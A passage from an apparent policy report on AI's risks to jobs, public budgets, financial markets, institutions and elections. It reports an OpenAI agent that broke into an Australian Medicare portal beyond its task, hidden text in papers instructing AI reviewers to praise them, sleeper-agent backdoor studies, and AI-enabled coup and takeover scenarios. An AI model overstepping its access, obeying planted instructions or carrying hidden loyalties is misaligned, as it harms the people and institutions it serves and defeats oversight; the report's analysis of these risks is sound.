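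Evidence from Europe is more limited but similar. The German research institute ifo found that employment in the EU's most exposed occupations was 5.2% higher at the end of 2024 than before ChatGPT, according to Wiener Zeitung's *Warum der Arbeitsmarkt für Berufseinsteiger:innen immer härter wird*. In Germany, though, about 34,000 fewer people aged 20 to 24 were working full-time in AI-intensive jobs than expected.

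Together, these studies show a slow change in who gets hired rather than a sudden shock. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline in junior hiring, and AI may explain part of what has happened since.

### How many firms use AI

Most American firms still don't use AI, so the absence of a shock so far is not very reassuring. In September 2023, only 3.7% told the US Census Bureau that they used it, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so later figures aren't directly comparable. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026.

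At that pace, it would take more than four years for half of firms to adopt AI. Adoption could speed up, and large firms account for a far larger share of jobs than of firms. Even so, at half a percentage point a month, a government has time to change its training programmes if it starts now.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares established employers in US industries after 1978 with firms that entered later, and argues that job losses appear before new jobs do. Early data may therefore overstate the eventual loss. But people still have to live through the years before the new jobs appear, and a firm that stops training beginners today will have fewer experienced workers in ten years.

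Unemployment insurance, the usual way of getting people through such a gap, does not fit this pattern of harm well. In most US states it pays part of a worker's former wage for up to 26 weeks and requires a record of recent work, so a 23-year-old who has never been hired gets nothing. Subsidies for first jobs and apprenticeships would reach her, and would be useful whether AI or remote work caused the harm.

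A large, sudden shock would also test whether governments could pay the right people. When the United States expanded unemployment benefits during the Covid-19 pandemic, criminals claimed them in other people's names. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated the fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion. AI would make false claims easier to produce, so governments have to set up identity checks before they start making payments.

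### What a fall in wages does to public revenue

Suppose a government collects 100 units in tax, half of it from taxes on work, including social insurance contributions. That share is close to the average in rich countries. If the country's wage bill falls 10%, taxes on work fall from 50 units to 45, and total revenue falls 5% before the government pays any extra benefits.

Some of the money comes back. If AI does the same work, the 15 units become profits for employers and AI companies, and the government can tax those. Benefits pull the other way. The rates here are illustrative:

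| Change | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|
| Taxes on work fall 10% | −5 |
| The government taxes the 15 units of new profit at 20% | +3 |
| Benefits replace 40% of the lost pay | −6 |
| Overall | −8 |

To close the gap from the new profits alone, the government would have to tax them at 73%. If AI also added another 15 units of profit to national income, a rate of 37% on all 30 units would be enough. Growth is therefore one of the most important offsets. Finding people new work quickly is another, since it both restores tax revenue and ends benefit payments.

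A country that buys its AI from abroad may be unable to tax the suppliers' profits. Without those 3 units, its gap would be 11. It could tax sales of AI services instead, although the suppliers might pass much of that tax on to their customers.

Relying more on taxes on capital also makes revenue less steady, because profits and share prices swing much more than wages. California depends heavily on what a few rich residents earn from investments, and in less than a year its budget forecast went from a surplus of nearly $100 billion to a deficit of more than $20 billion. A government that replaced taxes on work with taxes on AI companies would lose revenue in an AI market crash, just as more people needed help. It could save money in good years, as some oil producers do, but voters and ministers would have to leave the savings unspent until revenue fell. Separately, citizens might lose political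 influence once the state no longer needed their work.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, an American fund manager set a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program based its selling speed on the volume of trading in the previous minute and ignored the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

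At its lowest the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%, and a few shares traded at a cent. The Chicago exchange's safeguards then paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. This is the regulators' account, and people still argue over how much the one program mattered. In 2015 US prosecutors also charged a British trader who had been placing large orders he meant to cancel.

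A simple model shows why such a fall can grow so large. Suppose an initial fall of *x* makes other programs sell, pushing the price down by a further fraction *k* of that fall. That second fall causes a third, and so on. The total is

x + kx + k²x + … = x / (1 − k)

An initial fall of 1% becomes 2% if *k* is 0.5, and 10% if *k* is 0.9. If *k* reaches 1, the selling in this model never stops by itself. AI could raise *k* if many firms used the same few models and those models interpreted the same news in the same way. It could also lower *k*, because an agent that can recognise an absurd price might buy when simpler programs were selling.

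US exchanges now have circuit breakers that pause trading in a single share when its price moves too far too fast, and in the whole market if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. The whole market paused four times in March 2020, and each time trading resumed without a collapse.

The design matters, though. China introduced a similar system in January 2016 with a much lower threshold of 5%. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities dropped the system after four trading days. Circuit breakers also work only against panics caused by speed, so they wouldn't help much if AI companies' shares fell because investors had correctly concluded that they were overpriced.

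### What central banks found in 2025 and 2026

Regulators so far have little evidence that AI is driving markets. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little use of advanced AI in core trading, lending or insurance decisions, partly because firms found it too unpredictable. The committee thought the risk could grow quickly as the technology improved.

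Evidence is lacking partly because few authorities are looking for it. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, surveyed national authorities for its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Only a few of the 28 that replied collected data on whether AI was making markets move together.

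Members of the British Parliament accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI risks. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed, saying it was running simulations of AI agents that might all sell at once. The Bank's Sarah Breeden said in June that it was working with Germany's central bank and others to learn which features of an agent's design cause this simultaneous selling. She also raised the possibility of a switch that would stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

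The FSB has since finalised 12 sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. These should reduce mistakes inside each firm, but well-run firms can still all make the same trade at the same time. Preventing that requires someone to monitor the whole market.

By the summer, central banks seemed more worried about cyberattacks and share prices than about AI trading. In July the Bank of England said that risks from cyber and operational weaknesses had risen significantly and that share prices had become more stretched, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. In August Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB, warned G20 finance ministers that borrowing by investors, high prices, market concentration and optimism about AI could together amplify a market fall (FSB, 2026).

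Lenders could lose money if AI falls short of expectations, because companies that borrowed to build data centres may struggle to repay. They could also lose money if AI succeeds, because it may ruin software companies to which private credit funds have lent heavily. The Bank of England noted in March that worries about such loans had already led investors to ask for their money back from several funds, some of which limited withdrawals.

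### Dependence on a few suppliers

A bank that uses AI may depend on one company for the model, the computers that run it and data storage. The Financial Stability Board warned in 2025 that technology companies were increasingly supplying several of these together. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* gives 73% as the top three cloud providers' share of financial firms' AI infrastructure, but the figure is second-hand and may measure something narrower.

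In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted thousands of companies' services, including those of several British banks. Such failures are technically similar to the CrowdStrike outage. Their economic effect depends on how quickly customers can switch to another supplier.

Dependence on one AI supplier can cost a customer money even when the service works. Suppose a hospital pays an AI company $1 million a year, and moving to a competitor would cost $600,000 in staff training, testing and new connections to patient records. Over a three-year contract, the supplier can raise its price by almost $200,000 a year before the hospital would save money by switching. If thousands of customers were similarly dependent, they would transfer a lot of income to a few companies. Falling AI prices limit this only for customers who can switch.

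Hospitals and banks can make it easier to switch AI suppliers by keeping their data in standard formats and testing a second supplier in advance. This can protect any one of them, but they can't all switch at once. If a supplier with 40% of the market fails, the others immediately have to serve 67% more customers, and AI companies rarely have that much spare computing capacity.

Breeden asked whether banks should be able to take over each other's basic functions in a disruption, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022 under a programme called Power Banking. AI suppliers could make a similar arrangement. If only a quarter of the failed supplier's work was essential, such as payments, hospital records and benefit claims, the other suppliers would need about 17% more capacity to take it on. They could free much of that capacity by delaying requests to their image generators and shopping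 assistants, if everyone had agreed beforehand which customers to prioritise.

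## The institutional domain: courts, agencies, elections and the control of power

If computing capacity ran short, someone would have to decide which customers came first and make the others accept the decision. Societies leave such decisions to institutions such as courts, agencies, parliaments and elections. These institutions have to keep up with the cases people bring, decide them on proper grounds, notice their own mistakes and stop any one person from taking control.

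AI could interfere with these institutions in several ways. People can use it to send an office so many submissions that genuine cases wait for months. Outsiders or suppliers can gain control of an agency's decisions by influencing the software that drafts them. Staff can become dependent on systems they can't check. A leader could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation is normally needed to seize power.

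### Flooding an office

Imagine a benefits office that can handle 100 cases a day. Cases arrive at random, λ of them on an average day, and some take longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to decision, in days, is

W = 1 / (100 − λ)

| Average arrivals per day | Average time per case |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days |
| 99 | 1 day |
| 110 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 10 cases a day |

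If the office normally gets 80 genuine claims a day, 15 machine-written ones would lengthen the average time to 0.2 days, which hardly anyone would notice. Four more would lengthen it to a full day, and with two more after that, the backlog would grow without limit. Managers who watch only waiting times would get very little warning. The fake claims don't have to fool anyone to cause delays, since genuine claimants wait while staff read them.

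The best-measured flood of reports so far hit curl, a free software tool for transferring data. It has at least 20 billion installations, according to The Stack's *curl takes security reports summer holiday*, and a small team led by Daniel Stenberg checks the reports of security flaws in it. Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*, counted 477 reports up to October 2024, about six a month, of which 15.4% described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the volume more than doubled, much of it AI-written junk, and Stenberg found that fewer than 5% of reports described real vulnerabilities.

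He asked people to declare their use of AI, but according to LWN they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for valid reports.

By April most of the junk reports had stopped, and 15% or 16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Ending the rewards may have helped, but AI tools had also improved. The number of reports kept rising, and in May Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that the team was getting more than one a day. At those rates, the number of real vulnerabilities reported had risen from about one a month to nearly five.

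In July, the curl team accepted vulnerability reports only from customers who paid for support. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, judged that the break had gone fine. A software project can pause for a month more easily than a court can, but the break was still risky for curl because attackers could use the same AI tools to find flaws while the team was refusing most reports.

A better filter would have solved most of curl's problem in 2025 but much less of it in 2026, when most of the reports were worth reading. Courts could face the same change. If AI helps tenants who can't afford a lawyer bring valid claims, that is good for justice, but courts can handle the extra cases fairly only by deciding more of them.

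Figures for other institutions are less complete. In October 2025 the main online repository of computer science preprints stopped taking review articles that no journal or conference had peer-reviewed, because it was receiving hundreds a month and AI had made them easy to write. By the end of that year, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases involving material that AI had invented, such as false citations. His count does not show whether the total number of filings has risen.

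Public consultations were easy to flood even before language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A single college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Election offices are vulnerable because they work to fixed deadlines. In 2022 many American offices received waves of near-identical requests for voting records while preparing for the midterms. Staff could answer identical requests with a standard letter, but AI can make every request different.

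### Identity checks, fees and AI triage

Identity checks would have stopped most of the fake comments in 2017 and would make bans like Stenberg's much harder to evade. They don't stop a real person from using AI to file a thousand complaints unless the office also limits how many each person can file. They can also deter people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers.

Fees can reduce the incentive to submit junk. If a project pays $1,000 for each valid bug report, someone who submits junk with a 1% chance of acceptance gains $10 per attempt on average. With a $20 deposit, returned only for valid reports, he loses about $10. A careful researcher whose report has an even chance of acceptance still gains $490 on average. Deposits suit bug reports much better than benefit claims, where $20 may be a family's food money. Courts can waive fees for people who can't pay, but a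 flood of claims could then include waiver requests.

AI triage can increase an office's capacity without charging anyone. If 120 cases arrive each day and 40 are junk, a filter that removes three quarters of the junk leaves 90, and the average time falls to about 0.1 days. But if the filter also rejects 2% of genuine cases, about 400 people a year lose their claims without anyone reading them. These people need a quick appeal to a person, and the office has to keep enough staff to hear those appeals.

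### Capturing the decision

The filter gives attackers a new target. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers contained text, hidden from human readers, instructing AI reviewers to praise them. An agency that lets AI rank bids for a public contract could have the same weakness.

A supplier can also gain control of decisions without deceiving anyone, because whoever configures the software helps decide what counts as a good claim. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) gives the example of an AI filter that chooses which medical bills an insurer will pay. The patient learns that her costs have gone up, but not whether there was a good reason. An unfair rule is hard to challenge if only the supplier knows what it is.

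Agencies can reduce both risks by publishing the rules their software applies, giving reasons for each refusal and testing decisions against a second model from another company. Public alternatives also help. Hartzog and Silbey recall that when companies selling legal databases offered law schools discounts for training students on their products, some universities built free public databases instead.

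### Depending on systems nobody can check

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, think the damage extends well beyond bad decisions. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the law, universities and the press. They define an institution as the shared rules and values of a field, such as medicine, rather than an organisation, such as a hospital.

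Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI weakens institutions in three ways. It erodes expertise, because people who hand over a task lose practice and no longer teach it to their successors. It cuts short the arguments in which staff question a rule or adapt it to a new case. It also isolates people from colleagues they would otherwise have learned to disagree and cooperate with. Errors do harm because someone has to repair them, but accurate software also does harm because it gives an agency less reason to keep people who could do its work.

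The claim about expertise has the best evidence, though there isn't much of it. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, but people are poor judges of their own thinking. A stronger 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors at four Polish centres detected precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance and in 22% of unassisted colonoscopies afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall.

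Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract reproduced by Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they judge AI against ideal institutions and neglect cases where AI might fix existing faults. Someone without a lawyer, for example, has to compare imperfect AI advice with no advice.

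The constitutional scholar Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell. He thinks Perlman's question is somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are concerned with how institutions sustain themselves, not only with the services they deliver. But he also thinks people were losing their commitment to institutions long before AI, and that AI may only be speeding up the decline. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises Hartzog and Silbey's paper but wants it to blame generative AI specifically. That would exclude one of the paper's best examples, the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities used software to predict who was likely to cheat and wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud. Harsh laws and stubborn officials were also to blame.

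Perlman is right that "death sentence" goes far beyond the evidence. Still, an office that relies on AI can lose the ability to work without it, much as an automated water plant can. If the benefits office gets 80 cases a day and can decide 100 with AI or 40 by hand, a ten-day AI outage leaves a backlog of 400, which takes 20 days to clear once the AI is back. If experienced staff have left and the rest can decide only 10 a day by hand, the backlog reaches 700 and takes 35 days to clear.

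An office could protect itself with little extra work by having staff decide a random 5% of cases without AI. Staff would stay in practice, and comparing their decisions with the software's would reveal errors by both. These cases would also supply the baseline that Perlman wants. The office would have to keep doing this when it was busy, which is when managers would most want to stop.

### Seizing power with fewer people

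In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later. It credited the quick end of martial law partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI more capable than people could remove this protection, even in established democracies. They describe three ways it could happen:

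- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that answer only to him.
- **Secret loyalty.** People at an AI company build systems that pass every security test but serve a hidden master. The army adopts them, and they later turn on the government.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until nobody can stop them.

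The more people a plot needs, the less likely it is that all of them will cooperate. If each person has a 5% chance of refusing or informing, independently of the others, the chance that everyone cooperates is 60% for a plot that needs ten people and only 0.6% for one that needs 100. This calculation is rough because real refusals aren't independent. Soldiers watch what other soldiers do and often join whichever side seems to be winning.

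Copies of one AI model are even less independent. All 10,000 copies may refuse an illegal order, or all may obey it if someone has corrupted the model. Hartzog and Silbey think AI can't supply the moral courage of an officer like Stanislav Petrov, who doubted a missile warning in 1983. But a developer can train a model to refuse certain orders, and Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to set and enforce rules against this kind of misuse.

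Such a rule is hard to write. South Korea's president has the power to declare martial law, and the court took four months to rule that Yoon had used it unlawfully, whereas an AI system guarding the assembly would have had only minutes to decide. A narrow rule, such as never using force to keep legislators from voting, would probably work better than having the model decide who the legitimate ruler is.

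Some evidence suggests that secret loyalties are feasible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Auditors therefore need access to a model's internals or training data, which companies seldom give outsiders.

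There is good reason to doubt that a coup with few human helpers is possible now, because coups take physical force and armies still rely on people to fuel, repair and guard their machines. This reliance is less reassuring if a government automates its police and ministries over many years, and citizens also lose the influence that comes from the state needing their work and taxes.

Another objection is that a plotter who can't be sure the AI shares his aims may be handing power to it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a coup attempt would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter would have to trust AI to seize power and would have few people available to control it. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes a reckless one more dangerous, because his attempt could lead to an AI takeover.

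Opponents of a coup might also have AI. To make this more likely, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies share their best systems with several independent groups, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. The separation of powers could work similarly, with the legislature and the courts each having their own AI systems and technical staff, and no single official being able to change a military system's instructions. Sharing the best models more widely increases the risk of theft and careless use, so each recipient would need strong security.

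These protections have to be in place before anyone tries to seize power. A president who already commands a loyal AI workforce has no reason to agree to them and may be able to refuse without anyone's support.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The breach belongs to the cyber-physical domain and did little damage, but the aftermath tested an institution, because a government can't hold an AI company to account for a breach it doesn't know about.

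OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it found a way to make the Medicare server run its instructions, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Documents that the Australian government released in November, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, make it possible to count the delays, using Australian dates:

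| Event | Date | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
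| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 4 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. The Australian government never noticed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would look into why. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

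He also apologised for the delay, explaining that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A rule that gave companies 72 hours from discovery would have cut the 29-day delay to three days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. To shorten that period, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents during testing. OpenAI has since started doing this, and it alerted New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

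The threshold for reporting matters as much as the deadline. California already gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but its definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A break-in that harmed nobody might not qualify, and any report would go to California's authorities, not to the Australian government. If the threshold were very low, companies would report every odd thing an agent did, and the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle. OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

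A sensible law could require immediate notice to the victim whenever an agent enters a system without permission, however small the damage. It could require a fuller report to a regulator only in serious cases. Notice helps only if the victim reads it. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days later, after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told it.

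## The epistemic-cultural domain: shared facts, persuasion and ways of life

Courts can't judge cases and voters can't judge governments without some way of agreeing on what happened. The epistemic part of this domain is how a society reaches that agreement, through reporting, science, public records and ordinary conversation. The cultural part is what people pass on to each other, including values, skills and relationships. Reporters may disprove a false story within a day, but a skill that one generation stops teaching can be very hard to recover.

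### Fakes, fake crowds and false denials

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accusing James Talarico of misconduct appeared online. Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, still won the election. The video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the claim when NewsGuard, a company that monitors disinformation, asked about it. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that the tools cited fact-checkers when AFP tried them later.

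Impersonation works because people trust familiar faces and voices. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies and found that people correctly told real media from fakes about 56% of the time, little better than guessing. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots the Brennan Center tested in 2026 could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made them. Ahmed also describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 of their stories in real news outlets.

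Fakes also give people an excuse to dismiss real evidence, which is called the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was an AI fake, although thousands of people had been there (Atlantic Council, 2024). Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. They ran those experiments before convincing AI video was common, so video may already be weaker protection against false denials.

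Other exploits include persuasion tailored to each person and crowds of fake personas. People's ideas can also become more alike, and their skills can fade, without anyone intending it.

### What makes a model persuasive

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

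Tailoring the argument to the person shifted opinions by only about 0.4 points more. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence made a much bigger difference, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times more computing power would add 1.6 points.

They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Many laptops can run a model that small. The adaptation buffer for persuasion may therefore already have been close to zero.

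The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to require accuracy without making the model much less persuasive.

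### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held text conversations with an AI model or a human and were not told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinions compared with a chat about something non-political:

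| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

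AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

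In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21p and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

### From a conversation to an election

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect or any effect on donations.

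The experiments also paid people to have conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes, with nobody arguing the other side. Suppose a campaign offers a chat to every voter in an electorate of one million, 2% accept, and one in 25 of those switches sides. That moves 800 votes and shifts the margin by 1,600, or 0.16 percentage points. This would decide only a very close race, and the other campaign could do the same.

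Voters may also be harder to move on candidates than on policies. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, where voters had been less exposed to campaigning, similar conversations moved voters who opposed the promoted candidate about 10 points.

The US midterms of November 2026 were an imperfect test of AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One advertisement showed a Democratic candidate and his allies hiding in a Trojan horse. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost, as KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're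 probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports. The advertisements did not overcome a strong swing to the Democrats, but the Republicans might have lost by more without them.

Fake accounts drew a small share of views. The monitoring company Cyabra estimated that one in nine posts about six races came from inauthentic accounts, yet real users received 99.8% of the views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. If the one-in-nine share held on X, the average fake post got about a sixtieth as many views as a real one.

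Chatbots don't have this problem, because people come to them with questions. Two in five Americans surveyed said they had used AI tools to look for election information, AFP reports. A non-profit tested seven chatbots in October and found that 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active in the tests, but the non-profit said it got similar results through Claude's ordinary website.

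These mistakes may have mattered more than the advertisements, because a voter who trusts the wrong registration deadline loses her vote even if nobody has changed her mind.

### The dispute over AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect fake accounts to become much more capable. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Posting the same thing at the same time exposed older bot networks, and a swarm could avoid doing that.

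A swarm could do harm by faking agreement, even if it made no good arguments. Suppose 101 people judge a claim independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, so a reader who counts opinions will seldom go wrong. If 30 fake accounts that all support the wrong answer are added, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time, even though none of the 101 people has changed their mind.

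Schroeder and colleagues also worry about harassment that drives people out of public life, and about propaganda written for the web crawlers that collect training data. They cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. They don't expect well-meaning swarms to cancel out the malicious ones, because outrage spreads more easily than civil argument and honest groups can't use deception.

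Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, think such fears are exaggerated. AI did not have the large effect on the 2024 elections that many people predicted, and they expect the same in future because voters have long-standing loyalties, audiences are hard to reach, and most attempts at mass persuasion fail. They cite a review of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. They worry more about politicians who lie and rules that stop people voting, and think alarm about AI could itself damage trust in democracy.

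*Generative Propaganda* (2025) supports part of this with evidence from Taiwan and India, where fear of prosecution and reputational damage held back people who might have used AI to deceive. But data on how campaigns use AI are still poor. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes researchers who had to build their own archive of AI-generated campaign material.

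Simon and Altay's argument about elections is the stronger one so far. Before AI, Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. But much of the evidence that persuasion is weak comes from advertisements, which don't allow a back-and-forth. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with an AI model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. If swarms become a serious threat, fake accounts would probably attract a growing share of real people's attention, so platforms should let independent researchers measure that share.

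### When AI corrects false beliefs

AI can also talk people out of falsehoods. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect showed no sign of fading after two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

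This was striking because many psychologists had thought that evidence would rarely persuade people who believe conspiracy theories. Later work by Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked just as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Ordinary use of AI may also help, since Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found in 2026 that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

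But the same skill can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026 Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. A version without safeguards increased belief about as much as it reduced it, and the standard version had similar effects. Participants rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy. A second conversation reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

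AI can help people find the truth if its operator wants it to. A company that made accuracy the default could do a lot of good, but it couldn't control what others did with open-weight models.

### Writing, skills and company

Research on culture is much thinner, because values and ways of life change over decades and most experiments last a few weeks at most.

The best evidence that AI reduces cultural variety comes from studies of writing. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, especially those by the less creative writers, so each writer had a good reason to accept the help. But the assisted stories were also more alike. In another experiment, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI writing suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans,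 even about their own food and festivals.

These effects appeared while people were using AI, which doesn't prove that they think more alike afterwards. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks after its release. That suggests some influence on how people speak, but people can pick up new words without losing ideas.

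Loss of skill is better documented. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave almost a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower than them in an exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the harm.

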